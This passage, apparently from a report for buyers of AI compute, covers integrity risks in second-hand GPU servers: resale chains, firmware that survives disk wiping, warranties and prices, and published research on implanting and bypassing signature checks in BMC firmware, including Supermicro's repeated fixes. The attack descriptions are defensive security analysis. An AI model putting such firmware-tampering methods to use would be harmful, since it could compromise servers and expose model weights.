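# Second-hand servers and GPUs as an integrity risk for AI compute buyers

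## How a retired server reaches a new owner, and what can be wrong with it

Second-hand AI servers come from large cloud companies, which retire them and sell them, whole or in parts, to smaller clouds and AI laboratories. A typical server holds eight graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most of the arithmetic when a laboratory trains a model. Several kinds of business handle the equipment between owners. IT asset disposition (ITAD) companies collect retired equipment, erase its data, and resell or recycle it. Refurbishers test, repair and resell used equipment, and brokers match sellers with buyers.

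Earlier owners of a retired server may have changed the software inside it, a repair shop may have exchanged parts, and years of heavy use may have worn it. All of this can affect the server's integrity, meaning whether its hardware and firmware match their description and do only what they should. Firmware is software that is stored in chips on the hardware and runs before or beneath the operating system. NIST's *How Do You Protect Firmware from Attacks?* (2018) explains that firmware sits in non-volatile memory, so it remains when the power goes off. Wiping the disks does not remove it either.

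The second-hand trade in GPU servers is young. Linda Li, chief strategy officer of the electronics-recovery company Li-Tong Group, told Resource Recycling (2026) that most large operators replace their core servers every three to five years, and that the first real wave of GPU-dense machines would probably retire between 2026 and 2029. Li's company stands to profit from such a wave, but the dates follow from when the operators installed the GPUs. Because the trade is so new, much of what outsiders know about how servers are resold comes from ordinary servers.

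### From the rack to the new owner

Suppose a large cloud company retires an eight-GPU server. Until then, its own technicians have had physical access to the machine. Customers have not, but those who rent a whole physical server can sometimes reach its firmware remotely, which security researchers have tried on a commercial cloud. The company presumably records the repair history in its internal systems. Microsoft's *Four pillars of a successful circular datacenter hardware program* describes one such system, which plans each component's path and gives staff precise instructions for disposing of it.

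The next step is erasure, when the people with access are still the cloud company's staff or contractors. Amazon clears all data-storing media before its technicians take a rack apart at a regional hub, and Google has described checking each overwritten drive by reading the whole disk. Erasure can produce a certificate, which is the most precise document on the route. A sample from Oracle lists the start and end times, the chassis number, and the type, model, serial number, size and erasure status of each component.

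At the hub, the server is often taken apart. Amazon's technicians separate racks into components, check for physical damage, make minor repairs, and clean and test the parts, sometimes under simulated data-center stress. GPUs are among the parts Amazon most wants to reuse. In Dublin, a specialized contractor, re:Cycle Reverse Logistics, tests and repairs equipment for Amazon and sends what works back to Amazon's stock or on to third parties. Gassmann and Ellis describe similar disassembly at Google in *What we’ve learned in 10 years of data center circularity*. Microsoft also harvests parts, but according to its guide, selling the entire machine may be more practical when the valuable parts are hard to remove. An outside buyer may therefore get the complete server, or its GPUs in a chassis from elsewhere.

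Cloud companies reuse retired hardware themselves before selling the rest. *What Google's latest report means for ITAD* (Daoud, 2026) reports that Google harvested more than 7.5 million components for its own use in 2025 and resold 2.6 million. Amazon also puts internal reuse ahead of sale. The market therefore gets the hardware that its first owner had no use for. Much of it is probably surplus or out of date rather than faulty, but a buyer cannot tell which from the sale alone.

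Microsoft sells harvested parts through an online platform, where approved ITAD firms bid and each lot goes to the highest bidder. Contracts with manufacturers forbid it to sell some parts until their warranty support has expired, so those parts are sold without it. The firms that take the material must document what they did with every batch. Microsoft uses these records to calculate how much material, by weight, was reused or recycled, but they don't help the next owner find out where a particular GPU has been. Daoud identifies a gap in Google's reporting too, in the tracking of resold components after they leave Google's direct custody. Resource Recycling reports that equipment owners increasingly request tracking by serial number, which could narrow the gap if the next owner receives the records as well as the seller.

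The ITAD firm or refurbisher now has the hardware on site, where its staff can open, test, grade and strip it. According to Li, image-recognition systems identify a device's model, configuration and cosmetic grade in seconds. Cameras cannot detect altered firmware, however, because they capture only the outside of a card.

Some equipment goes through its manufacturer instead. In December 2026 Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) launched a resale program that includes GPU systems, and HPE offers its own testing, authentication, warranty and support for these systems (Kovar 2026, *HPE Launches HPE Recertified Program Amid Supply Shortages*). Manufacturers do not certify everything they resell. HPE's renewal center in Scotland, for example, works on a model of 90% wholesale and 10% certified pre-owned (Martins 2026, *Inside HPE Erskine*).

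The server may then be resold, perhaps several times. ServerPartDeals invites data centers, ITAD firms and other resellers to offer it GPU clusters (*Sell your Enterprise Servers*). Nodestream (2026) says the mid-sized GPU trade still relies heavily on brokers, though it was announcing a marketplace that competes with them. A broker may never see the machine, while warehouse staff and freight carriers have physical access to it. The paperwork may be only an invoice and a packing list, with serial numbers if the buyer insists.

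Finally, technicians from the buyer, or from the data center where the buyer rents space, put the server in a rack. A new record starts at this point, listing serial numbers, firmware versions and the results of any tests the buyer runs. Provenance, the documented history of who made, owned, stored and repaired a machine or part, may by now include little more than what the last seller passed on.

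### Code and settings that outlast a wiped disk

The erasure certificate addresses the seller's risk that a stranger will read data left on the machine. *NIST Special Publication 800-88, Revision 1* (Regenscheid, Feldman and Witte, 2015) defines sanitization as making access to the target data infeasible for a given level of effort. The current edition of that US guideline, *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (Chandramouli and Hibbard, 2025), is also about confidentiality. A seller can follow it perfectly and still hand over a server with altered firmware, so the certificate is not evidence of what code still runs in the machine, which the buyer needs to know.

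A used server has many components to check. NVIDIA's *DGX H100/H200 System Firmware Update Guide Version 26.07.2* has 26 entries for components of its eight-GPU server, though some are alternatives for the same slot. An earlier edition, *DGX H100/H200 System Firmware Update Guide Version 25.04.3*, also lists the high-speed network cards. Dell's *Statement of Volatility* for a smaller GPU server adds chips that hold only settings or identity data. Most of this firmware and data is stored in flash, a type of rewritable memory that keeps its contents when someone wipes or replaces the disks.

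| Where it sits | What it controls |
|---|---|
| UEFI flash chip | UEFI is the firmware that starts the main processor and loads the operating system. |
| BMC flash chips | The baseboard management controller (BMC) is a small computer on the server's board that can control the server remotely, even when the server is switched off. |
| Root-of-trust chips | A root of trust is a component whose correctness everyone assumes; it checks the firmware that starts after it. |
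| GPU firmware | It starts each GPU and sets its clock speeds and power limits. |
| GPU-tray controller and switches | The controller manages the board that carries the GPUs, and the switches pass data among them. |
| Network cards | Their firmware moves data between servers during training; some cards carry processors that run an operating system of their own. |
| Drives | Their firmware decides where data physically goes and keeps the drive's usage log. |
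| Memory-module configuration chips | They give the UEFI each module's size, speed and timing. |
| Power supplies and power-sequencing chips | They regulate voltage and set the order in which parts switch on. |
| Identity chips | They hold a part's model, serial number and manufacturing details. |
| Trusted platform module (TPM) | It stores encryption keys and a record of what ran at start-up. |
| One-time fuses in processors | A manufacturer sets these bits once and nobody can reset them; they can tie a processor to firmware that one server maker has signed. |

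Fuses can also cause problems for an honest buyer, because a processor locked to one brand's firmware may not start in another brand's board. VantaSpec's *Buying Used Enterprise Server Kit in the UK* includes these platform locks in its advice on what to check. Dell's document leaves out processors and other optional parts, so a buyer who relies on it alone will have incomplete information.

Administrators can update firmware without opening the server, either over the BMC's network interface or from the server's operating system, according to NVIDIA's *About Firmware Updates*. An intruder with the same credentials can do the same. Signature checks are meant to block any firmware the manufacturer did not sign, but protection varies by chip. According to Dell's table, the main UEFI chip is write-protected by software, but the operating system can write to the power supplies' microcontrollers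 and the built-in network chip during normal operation. The recovery copy of the UEFI has no write protection, but it can be reached only through the BMC.

A new owner can use the same update routes to overwrite the firmware it inherited. By NVIDIA's figures, updating the whole server from the preceding release takes a little over an hour and a half. But an altered BMC may be the component that carries out the update and then reports success. *Platform Firmware Resiliency* points out that BMC firmware can also help verify the system firmware at start-up, so the BMC firmware itself needs to be checked too.

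### Altered, misdescribed or worn

Three different failures can hide behind the phrase "a bad used server", and a test that finds one of them can miss the others.

Somebody may have altered the firmware on purpose. A firmware implant is malicious code placed in firmware so that it survives reinstallation of the operating system. Eclypsium's *Enterprise Best Practices for Firmware Updates* describes one example, LoJax, which also survives replacement of the hard drive. In an AI server, an implant in the BMC could shut the machine down during a training run or start it from a different operating system. A laboratory is likely to worry more about theft of a model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that make up the finished model. The weights pass through main memory, GPU memory and the network cards, and malicious code with access to any of these could copy them. The code would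 also need a way to send them out, and the BMC has its own network connection. Altering weights to make a model behave in a chosen way looks much harder, because the code would have to find and change the right numbers among billions without spoiling the rest.

A part may also differ from what its label or log indicates. A usage log is a device's internal record of its running hours, errors and repairs. A dishonest seller can reset this log or put a newer model's name on an older card. Even without fraud, a machine's identity may be only loosely tied to its hardware. Dell's server, for example, stores its service tag and a copy of its event log on a chip in the front panel, to help restore them after a repair. The usual harm to a training run from a misdescribed part is delay. GPUs in a large run generally work in step, so one card that is slower than labelled holds back all the others. A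 worn-out drive with a clean log may fail and destroy a checkpoint, which is a saved copy of the weights. A misdescribed part threatens the secrecy of the weights only if it had a security function, as with a drive that is labelled as encrypting but does not encrypt.

A genuine, correctly labeled part can still be worn from years of heat or damaged in removal and shipping. If a GPU fails outright, the training run stops and the operators restart it from the last checkpoint, losing the work done since. Silent data corruption, in which faulty hardware produces a wrong result without raising an error, is worse. During training, each GPU computes corrections to the weights, and the machines commonly average these corrections, so a wrong value from one card can corrupt the weights in every copy of the model, though it doesn't reveal them to outsiders.

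These categories overlap somewhat. Resetting a drive's log is tampering with stored data, but the drive's code may still work exactly as its maker wrote it, so the fault lies in how the drive is described. The problems also need different remedies, since reinstalling firmware may remove an implant but won't repair a cracked solder joint. None of these problems is unique to used equipment, but resold equipment is older, has passed through more hands and has fewer records.

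### Kinds of evidence

Sales and contract records show what sellers promise and how much equipment changes hands, but not the condition of any one machine. A laboratory experiment can prove that an attack or fault is possible on the model the researchers used, with the access they had, but it cannot show how often this happens in practice. Incident reports prove that an attack or fault has occurred at least once outside a laboratory. Counting them is a poor way to estimate frequency, because investigators seldom find implants they are not looking for.

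Measurements from large fleets come closest to showing how often machines break down or produce wrong results. They apply to a second-hand machine only to the extent that its age, workload and handling resemble the fleet's. Threat assessments are judgments about what an adversary could do and might want to do, and outsiders often cannot check the intelligence behind them.

Tests of hardware verification are most relevant to a server's identity and firmware. Many of them concern attestation, in which a device gives a signed statement of its identity and the firmware it is running. A verifier compares this statement with a reference value, the manufacturer's published fingerprint of genuine firmware. Such tests can show which components a valid signature covers and whether an attacker can forge one. They do not measure wear, which operators check with acceptance tests. These include burn-in,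 which runs hardware under heavy load for hours or days to expose weak parts before use. A server with a hidden implant can still pass burn-in without errors.

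## What sales records, prices and warranty terms show

Businesses that hope to sell used GPUs say that start-ups, cloud providers and other companies want them. SiliconANGLE's *Compute Exchange opens secondary market for used Nvidia H100 and A100 GPUs* (2026) reports that Compute Exchange, which previously helped customers find GPUs to rent, opened a marketplace for used ones on July 17, 2026. Demand centers on two NVIDIA chips, the A100 and its successor, the H100, which came out in 2022. A buyer submits a request, and Compute Exchange matches it with a supplier and helps with shipping and the transaction. The company says requests have ranged from hundreds to tens of thousands of GPUs. However, requests do not commit buyers to a purchase, and SiliconANGLE gives no figure for completed sales.

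Some customers use second-hand hardware through a service instead of buying it. On October 20, 2026, the Japanese company Extreme-D launched Raplase RCA, an infrastructure service for private AI that runs on GPU servers from the ITAD trade, according to クラウド Watch's *エクストリーム-D、IT資産処分を通じて確保したGPUサーバーを使ったAIインフラ事業を開始* (2026). Its partners are TES-AMM Japan, an ITAD firm that operates worldwide, and Cornelis Networks, a maker of high-speed networking equipment. Customers of such a service are one step further from the hardware's history than a buyer, because they would have to ask Extreme-D where a server came from.

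In the same month, the IT vendor Core 4 Solutions listed a decommissioned AI cluster of 300 racks on eBay for $59.7 million, with free ground shipping, according to Tom's Hardware's *IT vendor lists massive $60 million AI supercomputer on eBay*. ServerNews' *На eBay выставили б/у суперкомпьютер за $60 миллионов* (2026) reports that each rack holds four compute servers and three management servers, and that each compute server has eight A100s with 40 gigabytes of memory each. Every server has two CPUs. These figures match the advertised totals of 9,600 A100s (300 racks × 4 compute servers × 8 GPUs) and 4,200 CPUs (300 racks × 7 servers × 2 CPUs).

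Correct arithmetic makes the description consistent but does not show what condition the cluster is in. The listing is not evidence of a sale either. It ended on October 28, and PCWPlus could not tell in *Közel 20 milliárd forintért vehetsz magadnak 10 ezer Nvidia chipet* whether somebody had bought the cluster or the listing had expired. Neither ServerNews nor PCWPlus names the machines' previous operator, whose identity a buyer worried about firmware would want to know first.

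The large cloud companies publish their own totals, but these are hard to turn into sales figures. Microsoft reported a reuse and recycling rate of 90.9% for its servers and components in 2024. Its Circular Centers sort retired hardware for use elsewhere in the company, sale or recycling, and the rate combines all three. Microsoft calculates the rate by weight, so a recycled steel chassis can count for more than the resold GPUs that came out of it. The rate could therefore reflect a great deal of resale or very little. Google's count of 2.6 million resold components is more useful, although it doesn't show how many were GPUs.

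### Prices

Published prices for the same chip vary about fourfold. In China, A100 servers tripled in price after a smuggling crackdown and a customs freeze, and some cost as much as $82,000 (James, 2026, *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown*). Stoa's *The market behind AI hardware*, the home page of an online marketplace, lists a price for each type of GPU and has a tool that estimates the cost of whole servers. The table converts these figures and those for the eBay cluster to a price per GPU.

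| Hardware | Price per GPU | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| A100 (40 GB), cards alone | $2,500 | ServerNews' rough estimate of $24 million for the 9,600 GPUs on eBay |
| A100 (40 GB), with its share of the cluster | $6,219 | Core 4 Solutions' asking price divided by 9,600 |
| A100 (80 GB) | $9,490 | Displayed by Stoa, condition not stated |
| A100 in a server in China | $10,250 | Highest price in James, assuming eight GPUs per server |
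| H100 | $25,860 | Displayed by Stoa, condition not stated |
| H100 in a new eight-GPU server | $30,425 | Stoa's estimating tool, which carries the label "illustrative" |

Some of the price differences have ordinary causes. An 80-gigabyte card is worth more than a 40-gigabyte one, and a card in a working server is worth more than a loose one. Chinese buyers also pay more because supply is scarce. But most of these figures are estimates or sellers' asking prices. ServerNews values the main parts of the eBay cluster at about $28.1 million, less than half the price, but still calls the price reasonable because the lot also includes racks, cooling, power supplies and network cards. Stoa complains that traders rely on private quotes and outdated lists, though it has an interest in making the rest of the market look disorderly.

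Because prices vary so widely, a buyer worried about integrity cannot rely on a very low price as a warning that something is wrong with a GPU, as they could in a market with settled prices. An honest seller and a dishonest one could both quote $4,000 for an A100 without the price looking odd.

### Why owners keep old GPUs

The supply of used GPUs depends on what their owners could earn by keeping them. In December 2025 Mihir Kshirsagar argued in Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* that the second-hand market was too thin to support the prices NVIDIA's customers were counting on. NVIDIA was selling more than $115 billion of data-center products a year, far more than the buyers of older chips could absorb. Each new generation also did more work for the same electricity, so a data center short of power had good reason to replace its old chips. Buyers of used H100s need power, cooling, networking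 and expert staff, so the likely buyers are largely the same companies as the likely sellers.

Kshirsagar also noted that the rent for an H100 had fallen from over $8 an hour to about $2.10, which suggested weak demand for older chips. Within months, that part of the argument no longer held. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) found that the price of a one-year H100 rental contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. The figures come from the firm's monthly survey of more than 100 market participants, checked against actual transactions. SemiAnalysis sells price data and arranges some rentals, so it has a commercial interest in the market, but it also gives details that fit the trend. Some customers renewed their H100 contracts at the rate they had agreed to two or three years earlier, and some renewals ran for four years. New servers had also become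 more expensive because memory prices had jumped.

A rough calculation shows why this keeps hardware off the market. An H100 rented out all year at $2.35 an hour brings in about $20,600, before paying for electricity, space and staff. At that rate, its owner would collect Stoa's displayed price of $25,860 in about 15 months and still own the GPU. At $1.70 an hour, it would take about 21 months. An owner with a customer willing to sign for several years has little reason to sell. SemiAnalysis notes that AI laboratories that renew their existing H100 clusters also keep those machines from returning to the rental pool.

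Higher rents therefore postpone the wave of retirements that Linda Li of Li-Tong Group expected between 2026 and 2029, and the machines will be older and more heavily used when they arrive. Higher rents also give buyers more reason to ask why a particular machine is for sale. The reason may be harmless, such as a shortage of power for newer equipment. But when a healthy GPU earns this much, an owner would want to get rid of the ones that crash often first. Kshirsagar may still be right about prices once large fleets retire together.

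### Warranties that end with the first owner

NVIDIA's three-year warranty on workstation graphics cards covers only customers who bought the card new from NVIDIA or an authorized seller. Its warranty on consumer products also excludes second-hand buyers, and using one of those products in a data center voids the warranty even for the first owner.

The terms for the DGX Spark, a small AI server for offices and individuals, are similar. NVIDIA cancels the warranty when the first owner transfers the machine, except in South Korea, where the remaining cover goes automatically to the next owner. The hardware is the same in both cases, so nothing technical prevents a manufacturer from honoring a warranty after a resale.

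None of these documents covers the GPUs in a typical used AI server. NVIDIA's *Product Warranties* lists graphics cards, developer kits and the DGX Spark, but not the A100 or the H100. Many of those GPUs are sold inside servers from companies such as Dell, HPE and Supermicro, in which case the server maker's terms matter most. Dell has a procedure for registering a change of owner, and anyone with a server's service tag can look up its remaining cover online. But a lookup page may show cover that only the registered owner can claim. With any of these makers, a buyer is better off with written confirmation that names the serial number and the new owner.

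NVIDIA also sells complete data-center servers under the DGX name. NVIDIA's *Services for DGX Products Terms and Conditions* (2023) requires the customer to buy a support plan with the machine. The plan covers replacement parts and technical help, and it ends when the machine passes to another party. A second owner does not inherit it, even if the first had paid for several more years.

Several exclusions in the DGX terms would limit the owner's coverage on a resold machine even if the plan transferred. NVIDIA does not cover damage from improper handling, storage or transport, or from repairs by anyone except itself and its representatives. It also excludes compatibility problems caused by installing a part meant for another make or model. Removing the original case during a do-it-yourself repair voids the support altogether. All of these exclusions could apply to a server that a refurbisher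 has taken apart and rebuilt around harvested GPUs.

The clause on malware matters most for integrity. After a virus infection, NVIDIA promises only to restore the operating system to factory settings, which would not remove a firmware implant. The first owner of a new DGX has the same gap in coverage, but at least knows that nobody has run the machine before.

Even a DGX bought new and kept by one owner can contain parts previously used elsewhere, because NVIDIA may use refurbished parts for repairs, though the manufacturer has at least handled those parts.

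A later owner can do little about terms that NVIDIA and the first customer settled years before. *AI’s GPU Refresh Cycle Is Becoming a Stranded-Capital Problem* (Vincent, 2026) describes a talk in which Li made a related point, that operators should plan the next use of AI hardware before they first deploy it. A large cloud company could negotiate a transferable warranty when it orders thousands of servers, and would presumably recover some of the value through a higher resale price.

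### Manufacturer-refurbished, refurbisher-warranted and "as is"

When the original warranty is gone, a manufacturer that refurbishes its own equipment is in the best position to take responsibility for faults, because it has genuine firmware, the keys that sign it, a supply of parts and often a record of earlier repairs. HPE backs its recertified GPU systems, but not most of the equipment that passes through its Scottish center. Warranties on refurbished products can also be short. NVIDIA covers a refurbished DGX Spark for three months in most countries, compared with a year for a new one.

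A refurbisher that gives its own warranty will usually replace a failed GPU from its stock, so the warranty is useful only while the refurbisher has stock and stays in business. A buyer of several hundred servers should ask how many spare GPUs the refurbisher holds, since a stock of ten can't cover more than ten failures, even if the warranty promises to replace "any" failed card. Warranties commonly cover defects in materials and workmanship. That clearly includes a dead GPU, but it may not include an implant in a BMC that otherwise works, because the part has no manufacturing defect. The buyer can ask for a separate promise that all firmware is genuine and for the right to return any machine that fails a check.

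In an "as is" sale, the buyer accepts the machine with whatever faults it has. In the United States, those words ordinarily exclude the implied promises about quality that would otherwise come with the sale. Such a sale may suit a company that has its own test bench and spare parts and gets a large enough discount, but it is a poor choice for a small laboratory that plans to use the servers immediately with valuable model weights.

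Sellers' labels can obscure these differences. Stoa's estimating tool, for instance, has grades for new, refurbished and used hardware. Such a grade describes a GPU's condition, but the buyer still has to find out who refurbished it, what that firm tested and who pays if the GPU fails after a month.

### Access to firmware updates

The new owner may also need a valid warranty or support contract to get firmware updates. Some manufacturers require a login linked to one before customers can download firmware from their websites. If the contract ended with the sale, the new owner may be unable to download the files. Hewlett-Packard, whose server business is now part of HPE, introduced such a restriction in 2014 for some ProLiant server firmware.

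A buyer without access to the manufacturer's firmware updates cannot fix known security holes, which leaves the server exposed to new attacks. The buyer also cannot overwrite the inherited firmware with a fresh copy from the manufacturer. Other owners may offer copies of the files, but the buyer would then depend on the untrusted machine's own signature checks to reject a doctored one.

NVIDIA's position is less clear. Its *References and Guidelines* sends customers to the support portal to look for patches and upgrades, but does not state that a lapsed contract blocks firmware downloads. Paid plans tie support to a known customer and place. *GPU Expert Support*, for example, requires customers to register the products it covers, with the installation address where applicable. A buyer should therefore try to register a sample machine and download its firmware before paying for the rest.

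NVIDIA typically services a product for five years after it stops selling it, and then neither renews support nor maintains the product. High rents keep GPUs with their first owners for longer, and a server kept for two more years reaches its second owner with two fewer years of possible fixes.

The European Union's ecodesign regulation for servers, Regulation 2019/424, gives owners some protection. Manufacturers must keep a model's latest firmware available from two years after the first unit goes on sale until at least eight years after they put the last unit on the EU market. They may charge for this firmware, but the price must be fair, transparent and non-discriminatory. They must provide the latest security update free of charge from the day the model goes on sale until the same eight-year limit.

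These duties apply whether or not the person asking is the first owner, so they are valuable to second-hand buyers. But the regulation covers servers and data storage products, so it protects the buyer of a loose GPU less clearly than the buyer of a complete server with a GPU inside. The manufacturer only has to offer the latest existing update, which may be old. The regulation also leaves the owner to check whether the firmware already in the machine is genuine.

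### Custody documents and recycling certifications

Custody documents record who held a machine and when. A full set might include the list of equipment that left the data center, the carrier's receipt, the ITAD firm's intake record, the erasure certificate and the bill of sale. If the same serial numbers appear in all of them, the buyer has reasonable evidence that the server in its rack is the one the cloud company retired. Documents that also list each GPU and drive make it harder for someone to swap parts along the way.

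This evidence is only as reliable as the labels and records behind it, and some buyers have been sold used drives as new. It also doesn't show whether the firmware has been altered. Someone with the BMC password can alter it in the days between two signatures on the custody documents without changing any serial numbers. The erasure certificate covers only stored data. If something goes wrong, the custody documents do narrow the search by identifying the companies that had the machine.

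Recycling certifications are less direct evidence about any one server. R2v3 is the current version of a widely used standard for electronics reuse and recycling from SERI, an American nonprofit. Independent auditors certify facilities that meet its requirements, which include handling and erasing data securely, tracking equipment, and testing products sold as working. The certificate is good evidence that a facility has sound procedures and generally follows them, but it is not a test result for a particular server. A facility can erase every drive correctly without ever comparing a BMC's firmware with the manufacturer's copy.

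An ITAD firm could add much of the missing information at modest cost. Its technicians often switch the server on to erase the drives, and could also record each component's firmware version and save a signed attestation from every device that can produce one. Versions reported by the server itself are weak evidence, but the next owner could compare them with its own readings on delivery. A buyer of hundreds of servers has enough leverage to write this into the contract, along with a request for the first operator's repair history.

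## Experiments on firmware that survives a change of owner

In 2018 Eclypsium, an American company that sells firmware security products, ran the closest experiment to a resale. It tested whether a customer who rented a cloud server could leave altered firmware in it for the next customer. It ran the test at SoftLayer, a hosting company that IBM had bought in 2013 and made part of IBM Cloud. SoftLayer rented out bare-metal servers, which are whole physical machines that one customer uses at a time. When a customer returns such a server, the provider prepares it and rents it to somebody else, so many customers who rent servers are using second-hand hardware.

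### One server, rented twice

The researchers picked a data center that seemed to have few machines of a particular type, to improve their chances of getting the same one back. They noted the chassis serial number and checked that the BMC had the latest firmware from Supermicro, the server's manufacturer. They then copied the BMC firmware, flipped one bit inside a comment in a text file, and loaded the altered copy. Comments don't affect how a program runs, so the change was harmless but easy to look for later. They also added a BMC account with administrator rights, then returned the server.

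Once IBM had prepared the server for its next customer, the researchers ordered more machines from a different account until one arrived with the same serial number. IBM's process had removed the extra BMC account but had not rewritten the firmware, so the flipped bit was still there. The BMC had also kept its logs from the earlier rental and its root password, which gives full control of the BMC. A former customer who knew that password could have regained access more easily, without altering any firmware.

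IBM and Eclypsium disagreed about how serious the weakness was. According to Tech Monitor, IBM rated it "low severity" because a BMC has little processing power and memory, and because IBM had found no sign that anyone had exploited it. IBM also kept each customer's BMCs on a separate private network. Eclypsium scored the weakness 9.3 out of 10, or critical, on CVSS, a standard scale for the severity of security flaws. Eclypsium pointed out that the BMC has constant access to the server's memory and files and can send data to an outside network.

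Eclypsium had the better argument about what an implant could do. Even a small processor can copy a password or an encryption key. Separate networks make it harder for one customer to reach another's BMC, but an implant left in a machine is already inside the next customer's network. The lack of known attacks is weak evidence that none have happened, since IBM's process had not caught the altered firmware in the test. However, a CVSS score measures how easy an attack is and how much damage it would do, not how likely a used server is to contain an implant.

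IBM published its bulletin on February 25, 2019, nearly six months after Eclypsium's first report and a day before Eclypsium published its research. The Register's *After IBM SoftLayer fails to scrub bare-metal box firmware* quotes IBM's remedy, which was to rewrite every BMC with factory firmware before giving the server to another customer, even if the BMC reported that its firmware was up to date. IBM would also erase the BMC's logs and change its passwords. IBM was right not to rely on the reported version, because firmware can be altered, for example by flipping a bit in a comment, without changing its version number. The remedy may have taken time to reach every machine, since Eclypsium told Tech Monitor that it still had unauthorized access on the morning of February 26.

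One server is enough to prove that altered firmware can survive a provider's cleaning process, but not to show how many providers made the same mistake or how often anyone exploited it. The researchers also made the test easier by choosing a small pool of machines, which turned out to be of a make they already knew was vulnerable. MacSurfer's *Supermicro hardware weaknesses let researchers backdoor an IBM cloud server* mentions another cloud provider that, like IBM, failed to detect and replace modified BMC firmware.

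The test involved no refurbishers, and a careful one might rewrite the BMC firmware on every server it sells. But IBM routinely prepared returned servers and still missed the change. A refurbisher handles many makes and models, and may not be able to download the firmware for all of them.

### How a signature check works

The BMC in Eclypsium's test accepted firmware that its manufacturer had not approved. If it had checked a signature covering the whole firmware image (the file containing a complete copy of the firmware), it would have rejected the file over a single flipped bit. Signed firmware therefore seems like a possible solution.

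Signatures are especially important on a BMC because the other barriers are weak. According to Eclypsium, software on the server's main processor can send commands to the BMC over internal channels that require no password. A signature check may then be the only protection against someone with full control of the operating system, such as the renter of a bare-metal server.

*Cloudflare's approach to handling BMC vulnerabilities* (Chamorro and Weekly) describes a related problem. Two common BMC chips had built-in bridges that let software on the server read and write the BMC's memory. Cloudflare patched the machines that had vulnerable firmware and found no malicious activity. The buyer of a used server usually can't check for past malicious activity in the same way, because they don't have the former owner's logs. The flaw may be common in older equipment, because manufacturers kept shipping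 affected parts for years after it became public in January 2019 (Moore 2026, *Lights Out*).

To sign an image, the manufacturer first runs it through a hash function, which condenses any amount of data into a short fingerprint called a digest. Changing even one bit produces a different digest. The manufacturer then signs the digest with a private key that it keeps secret. Before installing an update, the BMC computes the new image's digest and uses the matching public key to confirm that the manufacturer signed it. The public key can be shared with anybody because only the holder of the private key can produce a valid signature.

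*Broken Trust* (Ivanov, 2025) examines Supermicro boards on which the BMC reads the public key for signature checks from its own flash chip, where the key is part of the firmware already in use. If a previous owner of a used server has replaced that firmware, passing its signature check is no longer evidence that firmware is genuine.

### Two rounds of fixes that failed

A BMC image includes a bootloader, which starts first, and a kernel, the core of the BMC's operating system. Some areas of the flash chip store settings that change in normal use, so the manufacturer's signature cannot cover them. The BMC therefore needs a list of the areas to include in the digest. On many Supermicro boards, the BMC read this list from the image it was checking, where an attacker could edit it.

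The trick would also work on a notary who checks a signed contract for changes but reads only the pages listed on a cover sheet. A cheat could replace page 3, move the original to the back, and change the cover sheet to point there. The notary would read only genuine pages and approve the contract, and the parties would then follow the false page. In the same way, a BMC could compute the correct digest from genuine code, approve the image, and then run the attacker's code.

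NVIDIA's security researchers found the flaw, and Supermicro released a fix in January 2025. Binarly, which sells software that scans firmware for flaws, found that the fix was not enough, and its *Check Your BMC Firmware Twice* (2025) identifies hundreds of affected Supermicro products. The dates in the table come from *Broken Trust* (Matrosov and Pagani, 2026), a conference talk by two Binarly researchers.

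| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| January 2025 | Supermicro released its first fix. |
| May 2025 | Binarly got around the fix and found a similar flaw in boards that use different checking code. |
| September 2025 | Supermicro released fixes for both problems. |
| October 2025 | Binarly got around both of the new fixes. |
| January 2026 | Supermicro released a third round of fixes, which held when Binarly reviewed them. |

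The first fix restricted where the listed areas could be and which of them could count as signed. But the BMC still searched the image for a list and used the first one it found, so an attacker could put a false list ahead of the genuine one. The second round of fixes required the list to be in a fixed place, but the BMC did not check that the list it read was the one the signature covered. On one board, Supermicro had also removed the first fix's restrictions.

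With the third round, editing the list or a significant part of the firmware also changes the digest, so the signature no longer matches. Ivanov (2026), in *Have you patched?*, reviewed the new code on two boards and concluded that it blocks this whole class of attack. Binarly promotes its scanner in these articles and gains from alarming readers, but Supermicro confirmed the flaws, and Binarly published images that demonstrate them.

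Binarly's *Supermicro BMC firmware update validation bypass* gives one of the October findings a score of 7.2, which would be higher if the attacker did not need administrator rights on the BMC. Those rights are hard for an outsider breaking into a data center to get, but the former owner of a resold server already had them. In January 2026 CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, recorded no known exploitation of the other October flaw, according to MITRE's *Supermicro BMC firmware update validation bypass*. Attackers have exploited BMC flaws in other products.

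### What the third round left open

Ivanov found that the latest firmware for both boards used the same public key as before, so Supermicro had not replaced its signing keys. Every older image with a flawed check therefore still carries a valid signature. An attacker who could install one of these images over the new firmware could reintroduce the flaw and exploit it. Such a downgrade was possible on one of the boards before January 2026.

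Ivanov tried to downgrade both boards after the final fixes and failed, but only because the old images store some parts in locations the new check does not allow. Matrosov and Pagani warn that downgrades may become possible again. If Supermicro had changed its keys, an updated BMC could have rejected the old images by their signatures alone.

On one of the boards, Supermicro also moved part of the check from a separate environment into the BMC's main operating system, where somebody who already has root access to the BMC could potentially bypass it. A corrected check also screens only future updates, so it does not detect or remove an implant that a previous owner installed before the fix.

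A root of trust should catch such an implant when the BMC starts. Binarly tested one board by using external equipment to write untrusted firmware directly to the BMC's flash chip, and the BMC ran it. The BMC chip supported a root of trust, but the result indicated that it was not enabled on that product. On a newer board that had the feature, Ivanov found that it checked only the bootloader, so an altered kernel still ran. A buyer who sees "root of trust" on a specification sheet should ask whether the manufacturer enabled it and which parts of the firmware it checks.

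The security team of CoreWeave, an AI cloud company, found another way into the same BMCs. An administrator could make a BMC run commands by entering specially crafted text in its email settings. Supermicro's *Vulnerability Disclosure* lists permanent compromise of the controller among the possible effects. Supermicro knew of no malicious use of the flaw.

Other vendors besides Supermicro have this problem too. In 2026 HD Moore, who runs the network-security company runZero, audited 282 firmware versions from 40 vendors, using language models for much of the analysis. He confirmed 123 flaws, most of which an attacker can exploit only with a valid login. The only protection he found on one vendor's updates was a checksum, which detects accidental damage but which an attacker can recalculate. Another vendor's BMC read its public key from a file that a user could replace. runZero's *Lights Out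 BMC Research* lists products from HPE, Dell and AMI among those affected, but does not specify which flaws apply to which product.

### From the BMC to the rest of the server

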